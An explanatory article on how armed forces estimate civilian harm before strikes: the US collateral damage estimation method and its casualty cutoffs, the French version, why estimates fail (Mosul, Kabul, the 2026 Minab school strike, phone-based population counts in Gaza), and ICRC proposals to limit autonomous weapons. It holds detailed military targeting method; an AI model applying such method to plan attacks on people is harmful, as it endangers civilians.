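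Legally, declaring a zone never removes civilians' protection. Under Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Staying at home or ignoring a warning to leave does not count as taking part. The warning may fulfil one of the attacker's duties, but the others still apply to those who stayed. Using a targeting program that classified people as hostile because they were inside a boundary would break the same rule.

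Under the Protocol, a declaration or an agreement can change the status of a place only to protect it. One side can declare a town undefended if the town meets certain conditions, and the enemy may not then attack it. The two sides can also agree on demilitarised zones.

The dispute has continued in more recent wars. In October 2023, Israel told people in northern Gaza by leaflet that anyone who did not go south might be identified as an accomplice in a terrorist organisation. The army then said it did not intend to treat people as members of the group for having stayed.

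## How do armed forces estimate civilian harm before a strike?

A boundary on a map is a poor guide to how many civilians are near a particular target, so armed forces also estimate the harm from individual strikes. The best-documented method is the American one, collateral damage estimation. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that the Pentagon has since released, describes it in enough detail to work through an example.

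Planners first check whether any civilians or civilian buildings are close enough to be at risk. If so, they change the weapon or how they use it until the civilians and buildings are outside the danger area. They estimate casualties mainly when these changes don't remove the risk. Under the 2015 rules, a high estimate could send the decision to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Pentagon has since dropped the casualty limit that triggered this referral, but it still teaches the rest of the method.

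### Five questions

The method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians and other noncombatants would the attack probably kill or injure?
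5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a more senior person have to decide?

These questions follow the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I fairly closely, although the United States is not a party to the Protocol. The last question combines a legal judgement with an administrative one, and the two can have different answers.

For a planned strike, trained analysts in an operations centre estimate civilian harm. When a target may disappear within minutes, the aircrew or a soldier directing the aircraft makes a quicker "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and they normally don't allow field estimates to include the most detailed analysis of nearby buildings.

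### The collateral hazard area

The collateral hazard area is the area around a target where the risk to civilians or civilian objects exceeds a set threshold. Analysts draw it by measuring a distance, the collateral effects radius, outwards from the aimpoint or the edge of the target. The radius accounts for how far the explosion's dangerous effects reach and how far from the target the weapon may land.

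A weapon can land in the wrong place because it misses its coordinates or because the coordinates are wrong. Analysts express each error as the distance that covers 90% of cases, and combine them like this:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If a bomb lands within 6 metres of its coordinates 90% of the time, and the coordinates are within 8 metres of the true target 90% of the time, the bomb will land within 10 metres of the target 90% of the time. This is less than the 14-metre sum of the two errors because they are seldom both large in the same direction.

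Analysts count any building that people could live or work in as a civilian building, whatever its size, but exclude animal pens and roofless ruins. In the early stages of an estimate, they therefore check how far the nearest civilian building is from the target, and treat a farmhouse 50 metres away the same as a tower block at that distance.

Density still has a large effect, because it determines how often the hazard area is empty. If houses are treated as points scattered at random, with 10 per square kilometre, about 73% of hazard areas with a radius of 100 metres would contain no house. With 300 per square kilometre, fewer than one in 10,000 would be empty. Halving the radius to 50 metres would raise that share to about 9%, which is why so much of the method consists of ways to shrink the radius.

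When the target is moving, the risk to civilians depends on how close it is to them when the weapon detonates. Planners can draw a circle around each civilian building along the expected route, rather than around the target, and strike only when the vehicle is outside every circle. If the enemy's radar truck left the market for open country, an aircraft could wait until the truck had passed the last houses. The crew would have to allow for the weapon's flight time, since a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in 20 seconds.

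### Five levels of analysis

The analysis has up to five levels. If the hazard area at one level contains no civilians or civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. The commander can then strike under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analysts move to a more detailed level with tighter restrictions.

| Level | What analysts consider | Restriction on the strike if the estimate is low |
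|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers almost every conventional American weapon | None |
| 2 | The largest radius for guided weapons | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead | That warhead or, for guided weapons, one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delayed fuze |
| 4 | How well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | As at Level 3, and bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target |
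| 5 | The expected number of casualties | The weapon and settings already chosen, and sometimes a time of day |

Level 2 applies only to guided weapons, so analysts considering unguided bombs or artillery go straight from Level 1 to Level 3. The Joint Chiefs strongly discourage using either at Level 4.

At Levels 1 to 3, the edge of the hazard area is where the probability of a serious wound falls below 10%. The calculation assumes a person standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that incapacitates the person and needs treatment at a medical facility.

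People can still get hurt when the estimate is low. If 20 people stood just outside the boundary, the analysts would estimate no casualties among them, but up to two might be seriously wounded on average. The true figure would usually be lower, because the risk falls with distance and the Joint Chiefs round the radii up.

Level 4 instead sets the threshold at less than 1% fractional structural damage to nearby civilian buildings, though elsewhere the instruction gives it as a "less than 1 percent probability" of such damage, which is a different measure. The threshold assumes that most civilians will be indoors, where the main danger is the building collapsing on them. This assumption does not hold for crowds in the open, so if there is a market, park or cemetery inside the Level 3 hazard area, the analysis moves to Level 5.

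The best way to protect people depends on whether they are indoors. When a bomb explodes underground, the soil absorbs its fragments, though the explosion throws debris out of the crater. A bomb that explodes in the air does less blast damage to buildings, but its fragments are more dangerous to anyone outside. The direction of the attack also matters, because most fragments fly forwards. The choice of weapon for a street could therefore depend on the time of day as well as the number of residents.

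Every restriction puts the attacker at some disadvantage. A delayed fuze may do less damage to the target, and approaching from the direction safest for civilians may take the pilot over enemy air defences. The Joint Chiefs describe the method as balancing the risks to civilians, the mission and the attacker's own forces. When civilians are close, commanders have fewer ways to attack and may have to accept more danger to their own forces.

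Some targets require a casualty estimate no matter how few people live nearby. These include "dual-use" targets, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town, and targets that the enemy has surrounded with human shields who are there unwillingly or unknowingly. If analysts can't tell whether the shields are there by choice, they must count them as protected.

### The casualty estimate

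At Level 5, analysts make this calculation for each building or outdoor area in danger:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the floor space inside the hazard area, counting every storey. Density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Analysts look it up in a regional table with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The released version lists homes, schools, restaurants, stadiums and many other places, but omits the density figures. Analysts can replace the standard figures with better local information if they have it.

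The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the strike would probably kill or injure, and it can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For guided weapons, it is 1.0 for an outdoor area that the hazard area touches and for a building that reaches into the inner half of the hazard area's radius. It is 0.25 for a building that reaches only into the outer half. Moving the aimpoint by a metre could therefore cut a building's estimate by three quarters, although the real danger would barely change.

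Suppose the radar truck is beside a market, with an apartment block a little further off. The block measures 60 by 50 feet and has four floors, which makes 12,000 square feet. Half of this is in the hazard area, all of it in the outer half of the radius. With invented densities, the calculation looks like this:

| Place | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Casualty factor | Estimate, day | Estimate, night |
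|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 6,000 | 4 | 10 | 0.25 | 6 | 15 |
| Market | 2,000 | 15 | 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 36 | 15 |

The affected area holds 54 people by day, with 24 in the block and 30 at the market, and 60 at night, all in the block. Yet the night estimate of civilian harm is less than half the day estimate, because the walls and the extra distance protect the residents. A rule based only on the number of people nearby would lead to a strike by day, when the danger to civilians is greater.

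The calculation has the same form as the earlier formula for expected harm, H = D × A × p, with the casualty factor in place of p. The earlier p included the chance that a machine would go wrong. The casualty factor doesn't, because the explosion is intentional and the analysts assume that the weapon works properly. The densities aren't comparable with census figures, because they measure people per unit of floor space. Four people per 1,000 square feet is about 43,000 per square kilometre of floor space.

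Finally, the analysts add any human shields they have counted and any casualties that specialists predict from a chemical release or a flood. They round the total up to a whole number.

### The casualty cutoff value

In the 2015 method, the commander compared this total with the casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. The estimate was low if the total was at or below the cutoff, and high if the total was above it at every available time. If the estimate was high, the Secretary of Defense or the President made the decision unless they had delegated it.

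With a cutoff of 40, the strike on the truck could go ahead by day or night under the restrictions already chosen. With a cutoff of 20, the analysts would mark it "Night attack only". With a cutoff of 10, both the day and night estimates would exceed the limit, and the commander would have to ask for approval.

Before doing that, the planners might move the aimpoint slightly so that the hazard area no longer reached the market. If the effect on the block stayed the same, the totals would be 6 by day and 15 by night. With a cutoff of 10, the local commander could then approve the attack only by day.

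The President or the Secretary of Defense normally set the cutoff in the rules of engagement for an operation. If they didn't, the regional commander could. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, American forces had a cutoff of 30 casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration, the cutoff for most targets was zero, so a single expected casualty required higher approval. The cutoff could also vary with the target's importance. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who held a senior post in the campaign against Islamic State, said that it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

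Gersten traced the cutoff to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. By his account, a Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer in Florida refused to allow a strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander whose strike fell under the limit could act without another argument. On this account, the cutoff was meant to give commanders freedom at least as much as to restrain them.

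Senior officers did not always scrutinize requests closely. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a cutoff of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have called only when he had a strong case. But if the senior officer never refuses, requiring his approval adds little beyond a delay and a record of who agreed.

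Even so, having to ask may have made commanders more careful about which strikes they proposed. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the cutoff forced a conversation, before an operation began, about how much civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought the zero value made outcomes worse for them because it slowed the campaign against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

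The article has no figures that would settle the disagreement. Comparing operations would be difficult anyway, because a leader who sets a low cutoff probably gives other orders to protect civilians too. Marc Garlasco, of the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the cutoff served little purpose because the Pentagon did not check its estimates against actual deaths.

### Why the number does not settle legality

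The cutoff only determines who makes the decision. That person still has to weigh the expected harm against the value of the target, and neither the cutoff nor the law of proportionality sets a number for how much harm is acceptable.

A strike can therefore be unlawful below the cutoff or lawful above it, depending on how important the radar is. If the truck carried a spare radar of almost no importance, 15 casualties could be excessive even with a cutoff of 20. A day attack might also breach the duty to take precautions if the attackers could just as easily wait until night, even if 36 casualties were proportionate.

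The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method for estimating civilian harm neither adds to nor reduces anyone's obligations under the law of war, and that commanders should not treat the estimate as the sole reason to delay firing on a lawful target. The method also does not limit self-defence, so troops under fire need not wait for an analyst's estimate.

The method is a kind of graded limit on people. As the danger to civilians rises, a local commander has fewer weapons to choose from and eventually loses the authority to decide alone. This works only if someone more senior has the time and knowledge to judge the strike. A similar rule for a machine would have to specify who takes over when the estimate is too high and what the machine does if that person can't answer in time.

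### The French version

*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), by CICDE, the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine, describes a method with the same five levels. CICDE calls this method totally interoperable with the American and NATO methods. CICDE, too, holds that an estimate neither authorises nor prohibits a strike.

The French and American systems differ mainly in how decisions move up the chain of command. The French doctrine has no casualty cutoff and assigns a rank of decision-maker to each level of analysis, so a commander who can approve a Level 2 strike may not be able to approve one at Level 4. Under the American text of 2015, the local commander could approve a strike that reached Level 5 if the casualty estimate was at or below the cutoff, whereas under the French doctrine, reaching Level 5 is itself a reason to involve a senior authority. A night attack on the truck,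 with 15 expected casualties, would probably go to a higher authority in the French system even if an American commander with a cutoff of 20 could approve it.

French leaders can also choose the risk threshold. At Levels 1 to 4, the risk to civilians stays constant at a value the defence staff sets for the operation. The doctrine gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. A stricter threshold makes the hazard area larger, so more strikes need detailed analysis and a senior decision. Leaders can therefore tighten the whole system at once without setting an acceptable number of casualties. At Level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and under the doctrine, the decision-maker should expect civilian harm.

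### What is in force now

The Pentagon has replaced the 2015 instruction several times. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the armed forces stopped using cutoff values in 2018 because they had not found them "effective or useful". The next version of the instruction, 3160.01C, left them out of the method, and version D followed in 2021.

The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a newer version, 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024. The school still teaches all five levels, and the longest lesson, at three hours, is the casualty analysis at Level 5. The course takes five days. Students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either must repeat the whole course. Military schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material, as does a NATO centre in Britain.

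The syllabus doesn't mention a cutoff value and directs students to government networks for the instruction itself, so it is unclear what now determines whether a Level 5 strike goes to a more senior decision-maker. The rules of engagement for a particular operation could presumably still include a cutoff, even though the general method no longer does.

The Pentagon's wider policy on civilian harm has changed more than its method for estimating that harm. In December 2023, it issued an instruction on preventing and responding to civilian casualties that applied from its most senior officials down to the services and regional commands. Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) traces the new policy to two reviews that began in 2021. One examined a 2019 strike in Baghouz, Syria, that killed dozens of civilians, and the other examined the battle to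 retake the Syrian city of Raqqa.

In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department began to dismantle the offices that carried out this work. Congress had written one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law in 2022, so officials could cut its staff but not abolish it without new legislation. The estimation method stayed in place. The Joint Chiefs issue it separately, and the targeting school was still teaching it in 2026. But the policy had also covered what the armed forces do after a strike, including how they respond when they have killed civilians, and an estimate made beforehand can't replace that.

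## How accurate are these estimates?

The American method predicts the harm from a weapon that works properly and hits the right target. In the 2015 instruction itself, the Joint Chiefs list what the method leaves out, and some of the worst recent strikes involved something on that list.

### What the method leaves out

The estimates omit people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as drivers and pedestrians. Suppose a car passes along a road every ten seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. A hazard area covering 200 metres of that road would contain one or two cars at any moment, but the estimate could still be zero. The Joint Chiefs advise studying people's routines beforehand, which helps planners predict when a weekly market will be crowded but not when a particular car will pass.

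The hazard area allows for ordinary inaccuracy but not for malfunctions, such as guidance failure. The published radii are for rolling ground and soft soil. The danger can extend significantly further on flat, open ground, so a strike in a desert may endanger a larger area than the tables show, though usually with fewer people in it.

The method also excludes secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently predict what will happen if a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target. In March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on the second floor. More than 100 civilians inside died. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted.

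The explosives were part of the problem, but the officer who approved the strike also didn't know that civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. The planners skipped even an informal estimate because Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the building and under immediate threat. An estimate might not have changed much, because it would probably have relied on the same mistaken belief that no civilians were inside.

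### Mistaking the target

In footnote 12 of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They cite operational feedback but give no figures. Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, has published military figures from Afghanistan that are consistent with this. According to these figures, about 70% of incidents resulted from failures to identify the target and 22% from malfunctions, while 8% involved harm that commanders had weighed and accepted.

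A check on civilian density can't catch a mistake about what the target is. Analysts count the civilians around a military target and generally treat the people inside it as the enemy. Suppose they mistake a lone van in the desert, carrying a family of five, for the enemy's radar truck. The hazard area contains no other civilians, so the Level 1 estimate is low even though the strike kills all five people in the van.

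The earlier formula for expected harm needs an addition to cover this:

H = D × A × p + q × n

Here q is the probability that the target is really civilian, and n is the number of people in it the strike would kill or injure. If q is 10% and n is 5, the possibility of a mistake adds 0.5 to H, even where D is zero. Density may still matter indirectly, because clutter can raise q in a city. But the analysts who estimate civilian harm don't work out q, as they are instructed to confirm that someone else has identified the target.

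On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, the crew of an American drone followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, then destroyed it in a residential courtyard. The strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, according to The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties*. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon had first assessed that the strike killed Islamic State militants preparing to bomb American troops.

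The Americans were wrong about both the driver and the people around him. An Air Force investigator later found that the people watching the live video had missed a child who was visible at the scene two minutes before the launch. The watchers didn't correct their original mistake during eight hours of surveillance, apparently because they interpreted innocent behaviour, such as loading water containers, as preparation for an attack.

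### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182, according to the American television station KEYT.

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Americans still labelled the school a military target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the preliminary evidence that the attackers aimed at the school itself. The deaths were therefore not a side effect of bombing the base, and even a perfect estimate of the harm around the building would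 not have counted the children inside.

The 2015 method had two safeguards that might have helped. Analysts had to outline the target carefully, partly to avoid protected buildings that sometimes stand on military sites. If they had no imagery less than 90 days old, they also had to tell the commander about the additional risk. It is unclear whether the current instruction keeps these rules or whether anyone applied them to Minab. Even when analysts give such a warning, it helps only if the commander acts on it. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

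Investigators also examined whether AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was the likelier cause. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that the Pentagon's investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter account of that report, puts AI in the headline, but it was one of four factors. The two explanations can both be true, because software that helps to select targets quickly could make an old, wrong label more dangerous if fewer people check it.

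As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had published no findings from the inquiry into the Minab school strike in Iran. In May, the US commander for the region said the inquiry was nearly finished and had been complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, Reuters). An official later said that investigators had submitted their findings in April, but that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Crust News (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the elections on 3 November.

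### Comparing estimates with deaths

Measuring the accuracy of these estimates requires comparing predicted casualties with actual ones over many strikes. A 2018 study of civilian casualties found that nobody had calibrated the formal method this way. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the study, told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings were systematically causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them. The study also said that the method might overestimate harm in some situations, in which case correcting it would let commanders carry out strikes that they now avoid.

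An accurate average would not be enough, since it could hide a rare disaster among many harmless strikes. Checking the estimates also requires a reliable count of the dead and injured, which the Pentagon doesn't have. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the Pentagon investigates civilian harm. For this review, which Congress required, the research organisations RAND and CNA interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military planners and staff of aid and human rights groups, and examined casualty assessments, investigation files and strike data.

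Researchers found that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm, especially when a strike hits a building. An overhead camera can show that a roof has collapsed but not who is under it. They also cite an earlier military finding that 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017 came from outside reports, so its own monitoring accounted for fewer than half. The percentage excludes casualties that the Pentagon rejected or that nobody reported.

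Missing records make errors in these estimates harder to fix. In RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), an American officer says that data is missing but can't say how much.

Outside counts of civilian casualties can be many times higher than official ones. For 2019, the Pentagon reported 21 civilian casualties in Syria, while Airwars counted between 490 and 1,118 (Tritten, 2022, *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*). In Afghanistan the figures were 108 and 559. Both kinds of count can be wrong. Airwars often relies on local reports that it can't check in person, and witnesses may attribute a strike to the wrong air force. The military excludes reports it considers not credible, but McNerney and colleagues found that it required more proof than it said it did, and that officials did not consult outside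 sources enough before dismissing a report.

To get around these problems, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and interviewed witnesses for *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in The New York Times Magazine. They also gave the American-led coalition the details of all 103 strikes they had found in three areas and asked which were its own. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, whereas the coalition's figures implied one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby, which fits the Joint Chiefs' footnote about misidentification.

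The sample probably exaggerates the difference. It covered inhabited places, while the coalition's rate covered the whole country, including strikes on open ground. Witnesses might also have hidden the presence of a fighter next door or not known about it. Still, the difference in locations can't explain the whole gap. Even if only one coalition strike in ten had hit an inhabited place, and every acknowledged death had happened there, the official rate in those places would be about one in 16.

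Better comparisons seem unlikely soon. As part of its cuts to work on civilian harm, the Pentagon stopped funding a database that could help verify reports of harm, according to The Intercept (2026). In May 2026, the top commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools.

### The civilian share of casualties

Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, collects English-language news reports of incidents in which explosive weapons killed or injured someone. From 2011 to 2020, civilians made up 91% of the reported casualties in populated areas and 25% elsewhere.

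The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the danger of a typical strike. If a bomb injures one civilian and nobody else, civilians make up 100% of the casualties, but if it kills 20 civilians and 80 soldiers, they make up 20%. The data also include car bombs and other attacks aimed at civilians, which a method for estimating unintended harm would not cover. Reporters may miss attacks in remote places. The charity counts people as civilians unless a report identifies them as armed, so it may overstate the civilian share where fighters don't wear uniforms.

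### Counting people in Gaza

Even if analysts identify the target correctly, they still need to know how many people are nearby. In October 2023, after Israel ordered people to leave northern Gaza, Israeli officers showed reporters a live map that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each area.

The Israeli magazine +972, relying on anonymous intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that the army used such estimates to calculate the harm from strikes on suspected militants' homes. The officers said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, the software counted a house that used to hold 10 people as holding five. They also said the army often did not check how many people were actually in the house, and one said the model had no connection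 to reality.

This method can fail even when the population figure for the neighbourhood is correct. Suppose four houses each held 10 people before the war and half of the residents have since left. The software would estimate five people in each house. If the remaining 20 had all gathered in one house because it had water or a basement, a strike there would endanger four times as many people as estimated.

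The figure for the neighbourhood could also be wrong. People returned home, and displaced relatives arrived from elsewhere. Gaza also had long power cuts and communications blackouts, so a silent phone might have belonged to someone who had stayed. If the software counted silent phones as departures, a blackout would have made a crowded area look emptier than it was.

The Israeli army rejected much of the +972 account and said it assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike individually. The magazine did not publish a set of estimates alongside the resulting deaths, so its report shows how the errors could arise but not how large they were on average.

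Newer data would help. The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm called for mapping where civilians are in real time before an attack, according to ProPublica.

### The military's reply

Armed forces reply that the estimates are deliberately conservative. The Joint Chiefs round the danger radii up, and analysts can base an estimate on the weakest building nearby instead of the nearest one. According to military figures reported by McNeal, fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations in Afghanistan caused collateral damage. If that is right, the full procedure works well most of the time, though the figure depends on the military's ability to detect the harm.

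This caution applies mainly to the weapon's effects. Rounding a radius up from 90 to 100 metres enlarges the hazard area by 23%, but it would not have revealed the civilians in the Mosul building. The Joint Chiefs don't use the method for live-fire training, because it allows more risk than they would tolerate there.

Many harmful strikes never went through the full procedure, so it would be unfair to count them as wrong estimates. Mosul is one example, and the attack on the hospital in Kunduz is another. The 2015 instruction doesn't require an estimate for aircraft guns of 105 millimetres or less, the kind the gunship at Kunduz carried. But commanders are most likely to skip the full procedure when they have little time, which also gives them less chance to notice civilians or a mistaken target.

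Following the procedures doesn't solve the problem of poor information either. According to Military Times (2022), RAND's researchers concluded that the Pentagon had followed its policies in the battle for Raqqa, Syria, and attributed the civilian casualties there mainly to conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence.

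## Should autonomous weapons be confined to places without civilians?

Commanders often know little about who is near a target, and they know even less when an autonomous weapon strikes hours after launch. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon everywhere and allow the rest only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit what the weapons may attack, for how long, over how large an area and how many times.

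Armed forces already follow many of these limits in practice. But Russia, the United States and Turkey have resisted a binding treaty, and even the fairly detailed draft that governments had in December 2025 did not require civilians to be absent.

### Two bans that apply everywhere

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Its main concerns are software that keeps learning after activation and swarms, in which many machines react to one another and may behave in ways nobody designed. The ban would apply even in an empty desert. That makes sense, because restricting where a weapon may operate doesn't help if the commander can't predict whether it will stay there.

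The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". The ICRC doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from probabilities alone. But armies already use probabilities to estimate where a bomb will land. The important question is probably whether anyone has measured those probabilities in similar conditions. Gunners have records of many thousands of shells, but a new swarm may never have been tested over a town while an enemy jammed its radio links.

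The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people directly. A person's legal status can depend on things a sensor can't detect. A civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell them is still protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. Surrender is also hard to recognise. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. States also disagree on what a white flag means. Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender.

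This ban would apply even on a battlefield with no civilians, since wounded and surrendering soldiers need protection there too. A limit based only on civilian density would not protect them. The ban would not stop an autonomous weapon from destroying a tank with its crew inside, because the weapon's target would be the tank. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also raises the concern that police forces might adopt anti-personnel weapons in peacetime once armies have developed them.

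### Limits on the rest

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* proposes two bans that would not cover all autonomous weapons. The remaining weapons would have to meet several limits at once, because each limit leaves a danger that another must address.

| Limit | What it controls | A danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | What the weapon may strike | Civilians beside a lawful target |
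| Duration | How old the commander's information can get | Civilians who were there at launch |
| Area | How much ground the commander has to know about | A small area can be crowded |
| Number of strikes | How often the weapon can repeat a mistake | The first mistake |
| Situation of use | Whether civilians are present | A civilian vehicle that the weapon mistakes for its target |
| Supervision and deactivation | Whether someone can stop an attack | Attacks that happen too fast, or after the radio link fails |

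The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Their status is stable, and they are easier to tell apart from civilian objects than other targets are. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon that identifies a type of military submarine by its sound is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but a weapon that targets utility trucks because enemy soldiers drive them could easily strike a family fleeing in a similar truck.

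Limits on duration and area complement each other. Suppose a munition flies at 200 kilometres an hour and its sensor covers a strip 5 kilometres wide. In an hour it can search 1,000 square kilometres, which might include several towns, so a one-hour limit alone would leave the commander with far too much ground to check. Confining the munition to 100 square kilometres would make checking much easier, but without a time limit, the commander's information about that ground could still go out of date.

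A cap on the number of strikes matters because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake. If a program mistakes civilian weather radars for military ones, 20 munitions that use it could destroy 20 weather radars before anyone notices the pattern. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains such a cap. Its ban excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet several other conditions, including that each submunition must detect and engage a single target object.

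The ICRC's rule that civilians must be absent is stricter than the law of proportionality, for a good reason. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target will trigger a strike, what it will be worth by then or who will be next to it, and so can't properly weigh the target's value against the harm to civilians. If there are no civilians, there is almost nothing to weigh against that value, and the commander doesn't need to make the calculation.

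A treaty would still have to define when civilians are "absent". Hardly any country has large areas that a commander can be certain are empty, since a shepherd or a repair crew might turn up anywhere. A workable rule would need to specify how recently someone must have checked the area and how much doubt is acceptable.

Finally, the ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. If that isn't possible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself once it no longer served its purpose, with a backup in case this failed. States agreed to a similar rule for sea mines in 1907, requiring certain mines to become harmless once the user had lost control of them.

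### Three weapons under the proposal

The gun that defends a ship against missiles would meet the ICRC's conditions most easily, at least on the open sea. It fires at a narrow class of targets within a few kilometres, and the crew can switch it off. In a busy strait, ferries and airliners could be within range, and the crew might have to stop the gun from firing automatically when an attack was hardest to detect early.

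A loitering munition that searches for radars meets the limit on targets but may exceed those on duration and area, and some versions may not let anyone intervene. Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could still use one for a short time over empty ground. That restriction would make the weapon much less useful, because the main reason to launch one is that nobody knows where the radars are. The limits are harder to satisfy when the commander knows less about the radars' locations, which is also when the weapon is more useful.

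The war in Ukraine has produced a borderline case. Both sides jam drones' radio links, often most heavily near the target, so developers have given some drones terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone flies the last stretch without the link. If it locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 18 seconds after the pilot's choice, so the pilot's information is still recent.

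The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that someone has already chosen. Its limits therefore wouldn't apply to this drone, even in a village, although the ordinary rules of war would. This seems right as long as the drone stays on the chosen vehicle. But if it loses sight of the vehicle behind some trees and then locks on to another that looks similar, the software has chosen the target. An engineer might need to change very little to turn an aid for pilots into a weapon that finds its own targets.

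In September 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group on these weapons, tried to clarify which weapons the definition covers. According to a United Nations transcript, he said a "specific group of targets" means a group picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members of that class to attack, it still counts as autonomous. A drone that a pilot sends against three particular tanks would probably fall outside the definition, but one sent to find tanks would meet it.

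### Where the limits came from

Much of this thinking goes back to the 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC on limits to autonomy in weapons. The study groups controls into limits on the weapon (such as its targets and running time), controls on the environment (such as barriers that keep civilians out), and human supervision, and recommends combining them. Under this approach, an army that can't supervise a weapon closely could partly compensate by using it in a smaller or emptier area.

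Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has required autonomous weapons to complete their engagements in a time frame consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. The version of 25 January 2023 added the geographic area. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. Sari (2026), in a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the 2023 version.

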